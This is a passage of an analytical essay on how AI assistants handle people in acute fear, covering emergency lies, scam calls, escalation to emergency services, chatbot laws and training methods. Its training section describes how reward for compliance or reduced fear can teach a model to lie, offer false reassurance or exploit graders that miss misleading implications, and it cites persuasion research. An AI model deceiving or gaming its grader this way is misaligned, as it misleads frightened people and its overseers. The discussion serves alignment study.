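No experiment has measured how much lying to people in an emergency reduces their trust. The nearest evidence is that people become more anxious and less cooperative when they sense that officials are withholding information. Although a rule against lying may one day lead to the death of the man in the corridor, it is still the better rule for a system that speaks to so many people, because cases where only a lie would work are rare and the system is bad at recognising them.

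Research on AI persuasion adds another reason for restraint. In experiments published by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training models specifically to persuade raised their persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make them less accurate. Discussing politics is very different from persuading someone to evacuate, and the participants were not afraid. But a model rewarded each time a frightened person obeys could similarly learn to make false statements, even if nobody intended it to lie.

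### Breaking a fraudster's hold

The false police officer in Case C fails every test. The threat he describes is false, the fear he creates is aimed at the wrong people, and no danger justifies his urgency. The transfer is hard to reverse, and he will never explain himself. An assistant that sees this happening may have only one or two messages to stop it.

When a fraudster on the phone is pressing a frightened person to transfer money, an AI system might save the money by frightening the person more than the fraudster does ("You are seconds away from losing everything"), claiming to be the bank's fraud department, or pretending that transfers are down. But the first two tactics teach the person again that the right response to an alarming message is to obey it, and the third leaves them still believing the caller and looking for another way to pay. Telling them that they are too upset to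 think would be no better, because it makes them doubt their own judgement and rely on someone else's, which is what the fraudster wants and would leave them more vulnerable to the next fraudster.

The assistant should give the person a way to check the caller's story without trusting either the caller or the assistant. If the person has asked only how to make a large transfer urgently, the assistant should first ask whether someone told them to. If they say a police officer did, the assistant could write: "Don't move the money yet. This looks like a scam, because the police never ask people to transfer savings to keep them safe. Hang up and ring your bank on the number on your card." The message is firm, but every part of it is true and the person can check it in a few minutes.

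Fraudsters prepare people for this advice, so the person may reply that the bank's own staff are under investigation and that they must not tell anyone. Arguing about whether the supposed officer sounded genuine would be slow, and only the person has heard him. The assistant can agree with what is right ("You're trying to protect your savings, and that makes sense") and then offer a test: "You could tell him you'll ring the police yourself and call him back. What would a real officer say to that?" The check would delay a real officer by ten minutes, but a fraudster has to object, which gives the person evidence they can judge for themselves.

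The person may still insist on making the transfer and ask how to do it. Adults are entitled to risk their own money, but this choice rests on a false belief about who is calling, which makes it involuntary in Feinberg's sense. The assistant can decline to explain the steps, but it should say openly that it is declining. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to refuse as a transparent objector and never to give deliberately poor help while implying that it is doing its best. The person can still make the payment without the assistant. If they have rung the bank on a number they found themselves and the bank has confirmed that the payment is genuine, the assistant no longer has a reason to refuse.

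An AI agent with access to the account has more power, so it should take more care. If its permissions allow it to delay a payment, a short delay is justified while the person rings the bank, because they can still send the money later but may never get it back. The agent has to tell them that it is holding the payment and why, because otherwise they would think the money had moved and might act on that.

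When the person realises what has happened, they may feel sudden relief, which can make people agree to things without thinking. The assistant should only suggest steps that protect them, such as reporting the call to the bank. It should also explain why it was so insistent and let them decide what to tell their family.

### What developers and the law require

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the Model Spec, which is organised around five values, on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI places broader commitments, which it calls red-line principles,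 above these values. OpenAI (2025) set them out in the October 2025 version, and Mowshowitz reports that the new version leaves them unchanged.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which lists prohibited uses of AI, has applied since February 2025. The table compares the three texts on the points that matter most for frightened people.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | AI Act, Article 5 |
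|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Claude should never influence people by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency | OpenAI will not allow the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm |
| Lying | Claude should basically never lie, even to be kind | Models should be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about | No general ban; deception counts only if it meets the conditions above |
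| Danger to life | By default, Claude should always refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the operator's instructions | People should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in OpenAI's own products | No duty to help |

All three allow an honest "Get out!" They differ most over the lie to the man in the corridor. Anthropic's text rules it out in almost any circumstances, although honesty is not among the absolute limits it calls hard constraints. The lie also seems to conflict with OpenAI's definition of honesty. Article 5 would probably allow it, because the lie saves him from harm. The law is a minimum standard, and a system could routinely deceive frightened people for their own good and still comply with it.

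Anthropic's text has a small inconsistency about manipulation. Its list of protections that operators cannot remove forbids manipulating users "against their own interests", which seems to allow manipulation that benefits them. Its general standard, without that qualification, is that Claude should never use persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. AI systems should follow the general standard here, because nearly everyone who manipulates a frightened person in an emergency can claim to be acting in that person's interests.

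OpenAI's protection for safety information is narrower because the company commits to providing it in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but only encourages outside developers to do the same. A banking or travel app built on an OpenAI model therefore has a weaker obligation when a customer writes that the room is filling with smoke, though other rules may still apply. The October 2025 version also told models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflict. Inaction is sensible for an agent about to delete files, but silence can be the most harmful response to someone asking which way to run. Askell and Carlsmith say more clearly that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe.

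A separate clause of Article 5 bans AI systems from exploiting people's vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm, but it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, not fear itself. It therefore doesn't protect a healthy, well-off adult who is terrified for ten minutes. The ban on manipulative techniques could still protect them if, for example, a fraudster used an AI voice to play the police officer in Case C. It would do much less for someone whose fear merely led them to accept a poor subscription, because the harm might not be significant enough.

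## Bringing in emergency services, crisis lines and trusted contacts

A chat assistant can tell the woman in Case A where to put her hands, but it cannot bring a defibrillator, examine the person in Case B or block the payment in Case C. It has to help each person reach somebody who can. The table lists the ways of doing this, from least to most intrusive.

| Option | What it needs | Who decides | How it can fail |
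|---|---|---|---|
| Urging the person to call | The right number for where they are | The person | They freeze, cannot speak or do not want to call |
| One-tap connection | The right number and a device that can make calls | The person | Nobody answers, or the person is at a computer without a phone |
| Contact chosen in advance | The contact's details and agreement, and a reliable sign of danger | The person beforehand, then the company | The contact is asleep, has become unsafe, or was never set up |
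| Human review | The conversation, and enough trained reviewers | A reviewer | The review comes too late, or the text leaves out what matters |
| Emergency call without agreement | An exact location, a callback number and strong evidence | The company | Help goes to the wrong address, or to someone who did not need it and suffers from the visit |

For the options lower in the table, the company decides instead of the person, and it needs more information to decide well. Most alarms in ordinary chat are false, so an assistant should use these options only on strong evidence. It doesn't have to try the options in order. If a woman says her husband has collapsed, the assistant should tell her to call emergency services at once, without waiting for a reviewer to read her message.

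### Why a chatbot cannot simply call

General chatbots such as ChatGPT cannot phone or text 911, the American emergency number, or silently alert a call centre. A former dispatcher writing for Police1, a news site for police officers, explains why adding this ability would be hard.

An ambulance crew needs an address, but a chat service often has only a rough location based on the internet connection. That location may be an airport or a hotel, or even another country if the person uses software that hides their location. The call also has to reach the local centre that can send help, and the United States has thousands. If the call drops, the call-taker needs a number to ring back, but a chat account may have only a throwaway email address.

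False alarms are the other obstacle. Software that mistook song lyrics or a dark joke for a suicide note could send police to someone's home. Swatters already report invented emergencies to send police to a victim's address, and a chatbot that placed calls would give them another way to do it. The user may also be worried about a friend in another city, in which case even the user's exact location would send help to the wrong place.

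A button that dials from the person's own phone avoids most of these problems. The phone network routes the call, the call-taker has a number to ring back, and the phone usually sends its location. The person also decides whether to call, so the AI can't place a call because it misread a joke. The button doesn't help someone who has collapsed or can't safely speak, but it would be useful in far more emergencies than an automatic call and is much easier to build.

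The same article in Police1 proposes putting a crisis counsellor between the chatbot and the emergency services. The counsellor would receive a short summary, talk to the person and decide whether to call 911. This suits a suicidal crisis, where talking may be all that is needed, but it would only delay help for a fire or a cardiac arrest. Another proposal is a standard data alert that AI companies could send to call centres. Public safety staff would still make the final decision, but they would also have to sort through false alarms.

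### What companies do now

In early 2026, companies mostly kept to the first two rows of the table. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) compared the public policies of six developers for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. Anthropic used a classifier to trigger a crisis banner in Claude. ChatGPT combined hotline numbers with grounding exercises. When Google's Gemini flagged a prompt as high-risk, it redirected the person to crisis resources and did not continue the conversation. Meta left many safeguards to developers building on its models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had no published policy on self-harm.

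Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected suicidal users directly to a human helper or reported them to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might report an imminent threat to other people, but was not reporting self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. These are company policies rather than evidence of how the models behave, and they concern only suicide and self-harm.

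### A contact chosen while calm

In May 2026, OpenAI began to offer Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature that can alert a friend or relative. An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring finds signs of a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests how the user could start a conversation with the contact themselves. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the exchange, which OpenAI aims to have them do in under an hour. If they think the risk is serious, the contact receives a brief message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way, but no transcript. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, reviewers read a conversation for this purpose only after ChatGPT has notified the user.

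An hour may be quick enough for a suicidal crisis that lasts for days, but it is too slow for most cases of acute fear. Within an hour, a panic attack has usually passed, a person in untreated cardiac arrest has died, and the savings in Case C are gone. The feature also does not check for these dangers, and OpenAI warns that it is not an emergency service.

The idea behind it could still be useful for other kinds of fear. Someone who is calm can work out who would answer at three in the morning, who would stay level-headed and who would make things worse. In acute fear, the same person has less working memory for comparing these people and may choose nobody. Choosing beforehand also gives the company permission to contact someone, so it doesn't have to guess what the person would want, as a doctor treating an unconscious stranger does.

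People who have been suicidal seem to want the option of naming a trusted contact. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside ran focus groups with members of her organisation's peer support programme, and she told NPR (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026) that they liked the idea of choosing someone while they were thinking clearly. But the members had already sought support. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant to sign up. Many suicidal people believe they are a burden, and in their eyes naming a contact means agreeing to burden someone. The feature may therefore miss the most isolated users.

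The contact a user chose while calm can also become the wrong one. A partner chosen in spring may be the person the user is afraid of by autumn. OpenAI lets users change or remove the contact at any time, even during a crisis, so someone determined to be alone can cancel the arrangement. That is a weakness, but preventing users from leaving would be worse, because they may know something about the contact that the company does not, and because it would discourage people from joining. When someone removes a contact during a crisis, the assistant could ask whether they would prefer to name somebody else.

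The advance choice could cover more than one name. In Police1, the dispatcher suggests a safety profile with a verified phone number, a home address, emergency contacts and permission to share the person's location in a crisis. That would give a chatbot most of what it now lacks. A user could also record whether they would want an ambulance if they described chest pain and then stopped replying. People with a heart condition or frequent panic attacks might have good reason to fill in such a profile.

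Trusted Contact can't help people who don't know it exists. When NPR looked into the feature in September 2026, the reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen it mentioned. A colleague opened a new account, and ChatGPT invited her to choose a voice but not a contact. When she asked about the feature, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app, and acknowledged its mistake only after the reporter corrected it. OpenAI replied that the feature did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who show distress while typing. That is late to start setting it up, because the contact still has to see and accept the invitation.

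NPR checked only a handful of accounts, too few to show how many users had missed the feature. OpenAI described adoption as good but gave no figure. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would ideally like OpenAI to offer it to all users before any emergency. OpenAI could do that by asking one optional question when people open an account, much as a doctor's surgery asks every new patient for an emergency contact.

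### New Orleans

An AI system already answers a very few kinds of emergency calls in New Orleans. According to Carbyne, which supplies the system, one crash can prompt dozens of calls, and Karl Fasold, the director of the city's 911 service, has said that about a third of his call-intake posts are unfilled.

*No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (Orleans Parish Communication District, 2026) describes an AI system that answers emergency calls only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. The system asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, sends the caller back to the queue for a human. If the caller says yes, the system tells them that the service knows about the crash, and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have something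 to add but may otherwise hang up. The service has used the system since autumn 2023.

Few people outside New Orleans noticed the city's 911 AI until July 2026, when the *Shreveport Times* published Tyler (2026), *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls*. The headline ended "instead of a human", which suggested that the AI had replaced human dispatchers, but the article reported that it would pass emergencies to them. The *New York Post*, Fox and *Newsweek* ran similar versions, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026), and worried residents called city council members. The *Shreveport Times* changed the headline on 10 August to *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* and apologized the next day (Orleans Parish Communication District, *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911*, 2026).

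Tyler still warns in the revised article that speech recognition may fail with strong accents and dialects. The design handles most such failures by sending callers to a human when it can't recognize their speech. A mistaken "yes" is more dangerous. A frightened driver might say yes, hear that the service already knows, and hang up without mentioning that a passenger has stopped breathing. The instruction to stay on the line helps only if the driver takes it in. The district reports that its compliance team has heavily audited the system, but its statement gives no error rate.

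OECD's *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, adds the objection that the service did not inform callers. In its account, the district says the AI tells callers they have reached New Orleans 911. It does not mention whether the AI also tells them they are talking to a machine, which would add about two seconds to the greeting.

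Fasold told Axios that he would readily use AI on the city's non-emergency line, where a mistake is an inconvenience, but never where someone could die. The crash system carries a small risk of a fatal mistake because it tells some callers that they may hang up. But it answers only when every operator is busy, so each duplicate call it clears lets someone else reach a human sooner. Whether it saves lives overall depends on how often a "yes" is wrong, and the district should publish that figure.

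### A good handover

An assistant that displays a phone number and ends the conversation leaves a frightened person to contact help alone. In health care, a warm handoff means the first helper connects the person directly to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Those adolescents were not in an emergency, but someone in acute fear is probably even less able to find a number, wait in a queue and start over.

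Complaints from 911 callers suggest what the assistant should prepare. *Supporting Callers' Needs in Crisis* (Zhang, Bhadani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 253 people who had called 911 about a medical emergency, interviewed 12 and held design workshops with another small group. Callers had trouble explaining exactly where they were and giving the patient's medical history, and they often didn't know whether anyone had sent help. About 84% of those surveyed had a degree and 88% spoke very fluent English, so the survey probably understates the problems of people who struggle with English.

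While the phone is ringing, the assistant can put the address on the screen with the other facts the call-taker will ask for. If the person in Case B develops chest pain, the summary might read: "Alone at home. Chest tightness for ten minutes, spreading to left arm. No fainting. Doctor diagnosed panic attacks last month." The present symptoms come first because a call-taker who heard "panic attacks" first might stop looking for other causes.

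A fluent summary from an AI assistant could reassure a call-taker too much, as a call from a health professional sometimes does. The summary should report what the person said, in their own words where possible, and leave out the assistant's diagnosis. The call-taker should still ask the standard questions.

The assistant should stay with the caller until a human answers, and then stop talking. During the call, a still screen showing the address is probably better than the small reminders that the article in Police1 suggests, such as to answer the next question with yes or no, because reading while listening gives the caller more to keep in mind. If a crisis line doesn't answer, the assistant should suggest a text line or someone the caller knows.

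Some people do not want to talk to a human at all. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists this among the difficulties the companies face. The assistant can ask why, because it may be able to solve the problem. For example, someone afraid of being overheard could text, and someone worried about the price of an ambulance could call a nurse's advice line if the symptoms allow it. The assistant should keep helping in the meantime, and it should not threaten to stop unless they call.

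### Sending help without agreement

Active rescue means sending emergency services to a person in crisis without their agreement. Crisis lines sometimes do this when they believe a caller is about to die.

The case for bringing in outside help is clearest when a suicide attempt is under way. Someone who has taken an overdose may lose consciousness before they can change their mind, and if they die, they have no chance to reconsider. Many people who survive a suicidal crisis are later glad to be alive, although their gratitude is not a reliable test of whether a helper acted well.

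The case against sending the police comes largely from people who have experienced such a visit. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, these people and others in the field say police visits are especially dangerous for minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. A visit may also end with doctors detaining the person in a psychiatric hospital. Some people avoid helplines or hide their suicidal thoughts to prevent this. Concealment may harm the most people, because it also affects those who would never have received a police visit.

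Neither side has good data. Researchers cannot randomly withhold ambulances from people who may be dying, and the interviews with callers to the 988 crisis line by Gould and colleagues left out those who needed emergency services. Ordinary records are also biased in favour of rescue, because they count a person the police find alive as a success but leave out anyone who told nobody for fear of the police.

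Predictions of suicide are also poor. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. If a company sent the police to all hundred, about 96 of the visits would be to people who would have survived that period anyway, and one visit might not save the others. This is a strong argument against active rescue based on a risk score, but a much weaker one against sending an ambulance to someone who writes that they have just taken an overdose.

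An AI company should therefore consider active rescue only when an attempt has begun or death is otherwise imminent, the person cannot or will not call for help, and there is reliable information about their location. A trained human should check the conversation first, so the company needs reviewers who can respond within minutes. The reviewer should request an ambulance or a mobile crisis team instead of the police where local services allow it. The company should also publish its rule so that people know what could happen before they disclose anything. If a user asks "Will you call the police if I tell you?", the assistant should answer truthfully, which for most chatbots today means saying that it cannot call anyone.

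These objections are weaker for other kinds of acute fear, because the woman in Case A wants an ambulance and people trapped by a fire want firefighters. But some frightened people have reasons to avoid official help. Earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues review found that people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods were often less likely to report emergencies because they distrusted the authorities, feared legal trouble or worried about the bill.

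### What the law requires

Two American states require some chatbots to refer suicidal users to help. California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing such a chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. They must also publish details of the protocol, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

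New York's statute, *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), goes further on detection by requiring AI companions to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, and companies that break it face penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

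An operator can meet the referral duty in either state by displaying a phone number. Neither law requires it to alert anyone, connect the call or check that somebody answered. From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many referrals they issued. That count won't measure whether anyone got help, and it would rise if an operator displayed the phone number to everyone who mentioned a bad day.

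On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which gives chatbot operators stronger duties toward children. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). From July 2027, an operator that determines there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to 988 or a similar helpline, or do both (final text reproduced in GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*).

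An operator can meet this duty with the helpline connection alone, although Lecher reported that operators will have to alert parents, and the legislators' own press release, California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, gives the same impression. The operator must tell a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves based on the child's conversations with the chatbot. An earlier draft, analysed in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), would have required operators to notify parents with linked accounts within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk. The final version involves parents later, but it allows for homes where the parent is the danger. An operator that does notify a parent must tell the child, and it must not use this option if the notice could put the child at risk of serious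 harm.

These referral duties all concern suicide and self-harm, so they do not require a companion chatbot to tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance or someone in a smoke-filled flat to get out. California's definition of a companion chatbot also excludes bots that companies use only for customer service. If the person in Case C asked their own bank's customer service chatbot how to move their savings, and added that they could not go on living if the money disappeared, SB 243 would not require the chatbot to give them a crisis line's number.

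## Training a model to help frightened people

A model acquires habits in training, such as asking about chest pain before it explains panic attacks. A law or company policy can require a chatbot to refer someone to a crisis line, but it doesn't teach the model these habits. Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict text and then shape its behaviour in several stages.

### From written rules to replies

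A written specification describes how the model should behave. For conversations with frightened people, it might require the model to deal with immediate danger before offering comfort, to ask for one action at a time, and never to promise help that nobody has sent. No specification can list every way a person might describe someone collapsing, so developers also need to show the model examples of the rules in use.

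Developers can train a model on example conversations that pair what a frightened person might write with a good reply. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its 2025 update, some by writing ideal replies and others by analysing or rating the model's own. A developer needs both clinicians, who know how panic differs from heart disease, and emergency call-takers, who know how to get a terrified person to start chest compressions. Some examples should also show a frightened person who is right to refuse, such as a caller who mentions a do-not-resuscitate order. If everyone who refuses in the examples complies after a firmer instruction, the model will learn to press everyone who refuses.

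Fine-tuning adjusts the model's numerical settings to make it more likely to write replies like those in the examples. The model copies the examples' length and layout as well as their content, so long examples produce long replies.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The grader is often another AI model with a rubric, a list of specific criteria. Narrow criteria seem to work best. Chen and Ma (2026) describe software that grades trainee emergency call-takers in Nashville. With local experts, they turned 1,651 protocol requirements into formal rules and used a language model only for small questions within them, such as whether the trainee had asked for the address. On 1,244 real calls, this method agreed with expert assessments about 95% of the time. The best method that relied on a language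 model alone, using step-by-step reasoning and retrieved reference material, agreed 88% of the time.

Safeguards outside the model act on a conversation without changing what the model has learned. They include human reviewers, classifiers that block replies, and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a company adds to every conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains why the company uses several layers of safeguards. ChatGPT's safety training could weaken in long conversations, so it might correctly suggest a hotline at first but break its own rules many messages later. The classifiers also let some replies through because they rated the content as less serious than it was. In an emergency, blocking a reply without replacing it can do harm, so the system should show basic safety information instead, such as how to call an ambulance.

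### Rewards that teach the wrong behaviour

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the grader rewards, and the measures that are easiest to collect from frightened people are poor ones.

Many chat services already collect approval through thumbs-up buttons. In Case B, "It's only panic, you're completely safe" would probably earn more approval than "Do you have any pain in your chest?" because it brings relief at once. If 95 of every 100 people who wrote such messages were having panic attacks, the reassurance would also be right for those 95, and some of the other five might die before they could complain.

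People under stress can also be wrong about who made a mistake. When trainees in Nashville reported errors in the software, recordings and logs showed that 28% of the reports concerned the trainees' own mistakes. One trainee had asked for an address, moved on without verifying it, and then complained about getting no credit. Chen and Ma point out that changing the software in response to such reports would have made the training less rigorous. For a chat assistant, asking for the rating a day later and explaining what the assistant had known at the time would help, but this would still miss everyone who had died or stopped using the service.

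Rewarding a model when a person's fear falls, as estimated from their voice or wording, has similar faults. False reassurance lowers fear at least as well as the truth does. With panic disorder, the model would be rewarded each time it repeated the same reassurance, so it would learn to reinforce the cycle that keeps the disorder going. A crude measure would also treat silence as calm, even if the caller had collapsed.

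Rewarding a model for getting people to comply is risky, even though it looks reasonable in Case A, where the caller needs to start chest compressions. Guilt, threats and invented facts can all make people obey, and the model gets the same reward whether its instruction is right or wrong. Hackenburg's experiments on political persuasion point to the same danger.

The numbers in this example are invented. A model tells people in a smoky building to take the left-hand stairs, which are clear. It earns one point for each person who takes them, and the table shows its average score per person.

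| Reply | Compliance only | 0.05 penalty for a false statement | False statements ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the left stairs." | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "Take the left stairs. There's smoke on the right." (true) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Take the left stairs. A firefighter is waiting there." (false) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |

If the grader rewards only compliance, training favours the lie, and the small penalty does not change that. A penalty above 0.10 would be enough here, but if a lie raised compliance by 30 percentage points somewhere else, the penalty would have to exceed 0.30. With a fixed penalty, training still favours lying wherever the reward from added compliance exceeds the penalty, which is likely to happen where people are hardest to persuade.

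Under a rule against false statements, a reply containing one scores zero, however many people obey it. The best remaining reply is the true one that gives a reason. In this building, 80 people obey it instead of 90, which is a real loss. The argument for accepting that loss is that lying would destroy trust elsewhere.

The rule works only as well as the grader recognises lies. Graders do not miss lies at random. If they did, and caught half of them, a lie would average 0.45, which is too low for training to favour it. But a grader might always accept a sentence like "Firefighters use those stairs", which may be literally true while implying that a firefighter is there now. Such sentences would then earn the full 0.90, and training would favour them. The grader therefore needs to know the facts of the scene, and it should judge what a frightened listener would conclude from the words.

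If a model is rewarded for the outcome, such as whether the person gets out, instead of for compliance, it no longer earns anything when someone obeys a wrong direction. But a lie that gets more people out still scores highest. A better reward would count the outcome only when the reply contains no deceit or threats. Training should also include scenes in which the system's information is wrong and the person has good reason to object.

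### What developers report

OpenAI has published one of the more detailed accounts of training a model for people in distress. For its October 2025 update, staff wrote guides to desired and undesired replies, checked them with outside clinicians, trained the model and measured it again. The table shows the results for psychosis and mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance (attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations).

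| Topic | Desired replies in automated tests, August → October model | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% → 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 42% | about 80% |

These measures are all OpenAI's own. The company used the same guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the automated scores partly measure how well the model learned OpenAI's definition of a good reply. In the automated test for psychosis and mania, undesired replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%, whereas clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies than from GPT-4o. The two comparisons used different earlier models, so the figures need not match, but the clinicians' judgement deserves more weight because it is less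 closely tied to the guides.

Even the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, which limits how precisely a model can learn the standard they set. If they had each called half of the replies desirable, chance alone would have produced 50% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be between 0.42 and 0.54.

One sample reply that OpenAI published may be too long for the frightened user it addresses, a problem these scores could miss. The user writes in terror that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and begs for help. The reply takes the fear seriously and states plainly that no aircraft can do this, which is honest and probably helpful. But it runs to more than 300 words, with eleven list items, five of them grounding steps, and ends with an open question. Someone that frightened may not get past the first few lines. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus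 5's replies were also longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. A rubric that gives a point for each good element encourages long replies, so it also needs a criterion for brevity.

In May 2026, OpenAI described the training behind its safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to a later one. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious risk arises. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to make better use of this context. In tests where the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within single long conversations, the gains were 50% and 16%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it is unclear how often the model still fails.

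The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note matters more than an error in one reply because it affects how the model treats the person in later conversations. If a note recorded a panic attack as a suicide attempt, for example, the model might ask about suicide the next time the person reports a racing heart.

A model's successor can lose some of these gains. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from 2026, found that they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat service. Results for Mythos 5.1 were mixed, and safety instructions in the system prompt again improved its replies. Changing a system prompt is quick, but a company that builds its own app on the same model has to write its own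 instructions. Anthropic runs some of its evaluations without the system prompt, which shows more clearly what the model itself has learned.

### Simulated callers

Training a model with reinforcement learning requires many practice conversations with frightened people, and it would be unethical to practise on people who are really afraid. Simulated callers are the obvious substitute, and emergency services already use them to train human call-takers.

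In *Sim911*, Chen, Chason and colleagues describe a system that simulates emergency callers, which Nashville's emergency service has used in its training classes. They analysed 11,841 recorded calls and labelled them by type of incident and by features of the caller, such as age, emotion and command of English. When a trainer requests a certain kind of caller, the system retrieves similar real calls for a language model to imitate. It also checks that the invented caller fits the request and gives an address that exists. Google Maps could locate 99% of the addresses, compared with 61% for the same language model without these additions.

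A later version talks to trainees over ordinary telephone equipment, with background noise. In six months, 190 people used it for 1,120 sessions. Chen and Ma had assumed that realism meant covering more types of incident, but Nashville's staff taught them that the variety of callers mattered more. Handling a call about a heart attack from a calm native speaker takes different skills from handling the same call from someone panicking in a second language. Variety matters equally for an AI system in training, which would otherwise practise mostly on articulate callers.

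A simulated caller can sound real without reacting as a real person would. Ten members of Nashville's staff rated Sim911 an average of 4.5 out of 5 for realism and 4.2 for its range of emotions. Six of them were training officers, who know real calls well, but they were judging how the callers sounded. The other measures of realism compared the callers' wording with transcripts. None of these measures tested whether a simulated caller obeys, misunderstands or freezes when a real one would.

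Simulated callers are likely to respond differently from frightened people. Fear limits what a real person can keep in mind and do, but in a simulation it mainly changes the choice of words. A language model playing a terrified caller can still read and remember a 300-word instruction, and it doesn't have to carry it out with shaking hands or move someone heavy. An AI system that practised on such callers could learn to give long, thorough instructions because they always worked in the simulation.

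The problem is worse when software plays both caller and dispatcher. *DispatchMAS* builds its callers from hospital records, using 32 types of complaint and six kinds of caller, including patients, bystanders and relatives. It adjusted the callers' speech to match just five real emergency calls and gave the dispatcher the same five transcripts, so the two may work better with each other than with anyone else. An automated classifier labelled 31% of the callers' language as fear and 25% as sadness, which shows that the callers used frightened words. *DispatchMAS* acknowledges that its simulation cannot fully reproduce extreme emotion.

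Developers could make simulated callers more realistic by building the effects of fear into the simulation instead of asking a model to act afraid. The software could hide everything after the first instruction from the simulated caller, drop some words, or impose the 40 seconds that Scottish callers typically took to get a patient flat. The simulation should then reproduce patterns from real calls that the developers did not build in. For example, simulated callers who voice a fear of doing harm should take about a minute longer to start CPR, as the Scottish callers did. Until a simulation passes checks like this, it is useful for finding blunders, such as an assistant that never asks for the address, but not for choosing between two good ways of speaking to someone.

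### From suicidal crises to fires, scams and panic attacks

Most work on training models to help people in distress concerns suicide and self-harm. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on suicidal crises alone and then tested it on fires, scams or panic attacks, so the evidence on whether such training helps in those situations is indirect.

OpenAI's scores are the closest to a direct test of whether training for one kind of crisis helps with another. The company had trained its models to respond supportively to self-harm since early 2023, yet the August 2025 model gave the desired reply in 77% of the self-harm test and 27% of the test on psychosis and mania. OpenAI gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and plans to drive around the clock. ChatGPT at the time might have missed the danger and explored the idea in a curious tone. The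 tests may differ in difficulty, because OpenAI picked hard cases for both, but the gap of 50 percentage points suggests that the self-harm training helped little even with a related kind of crisis.

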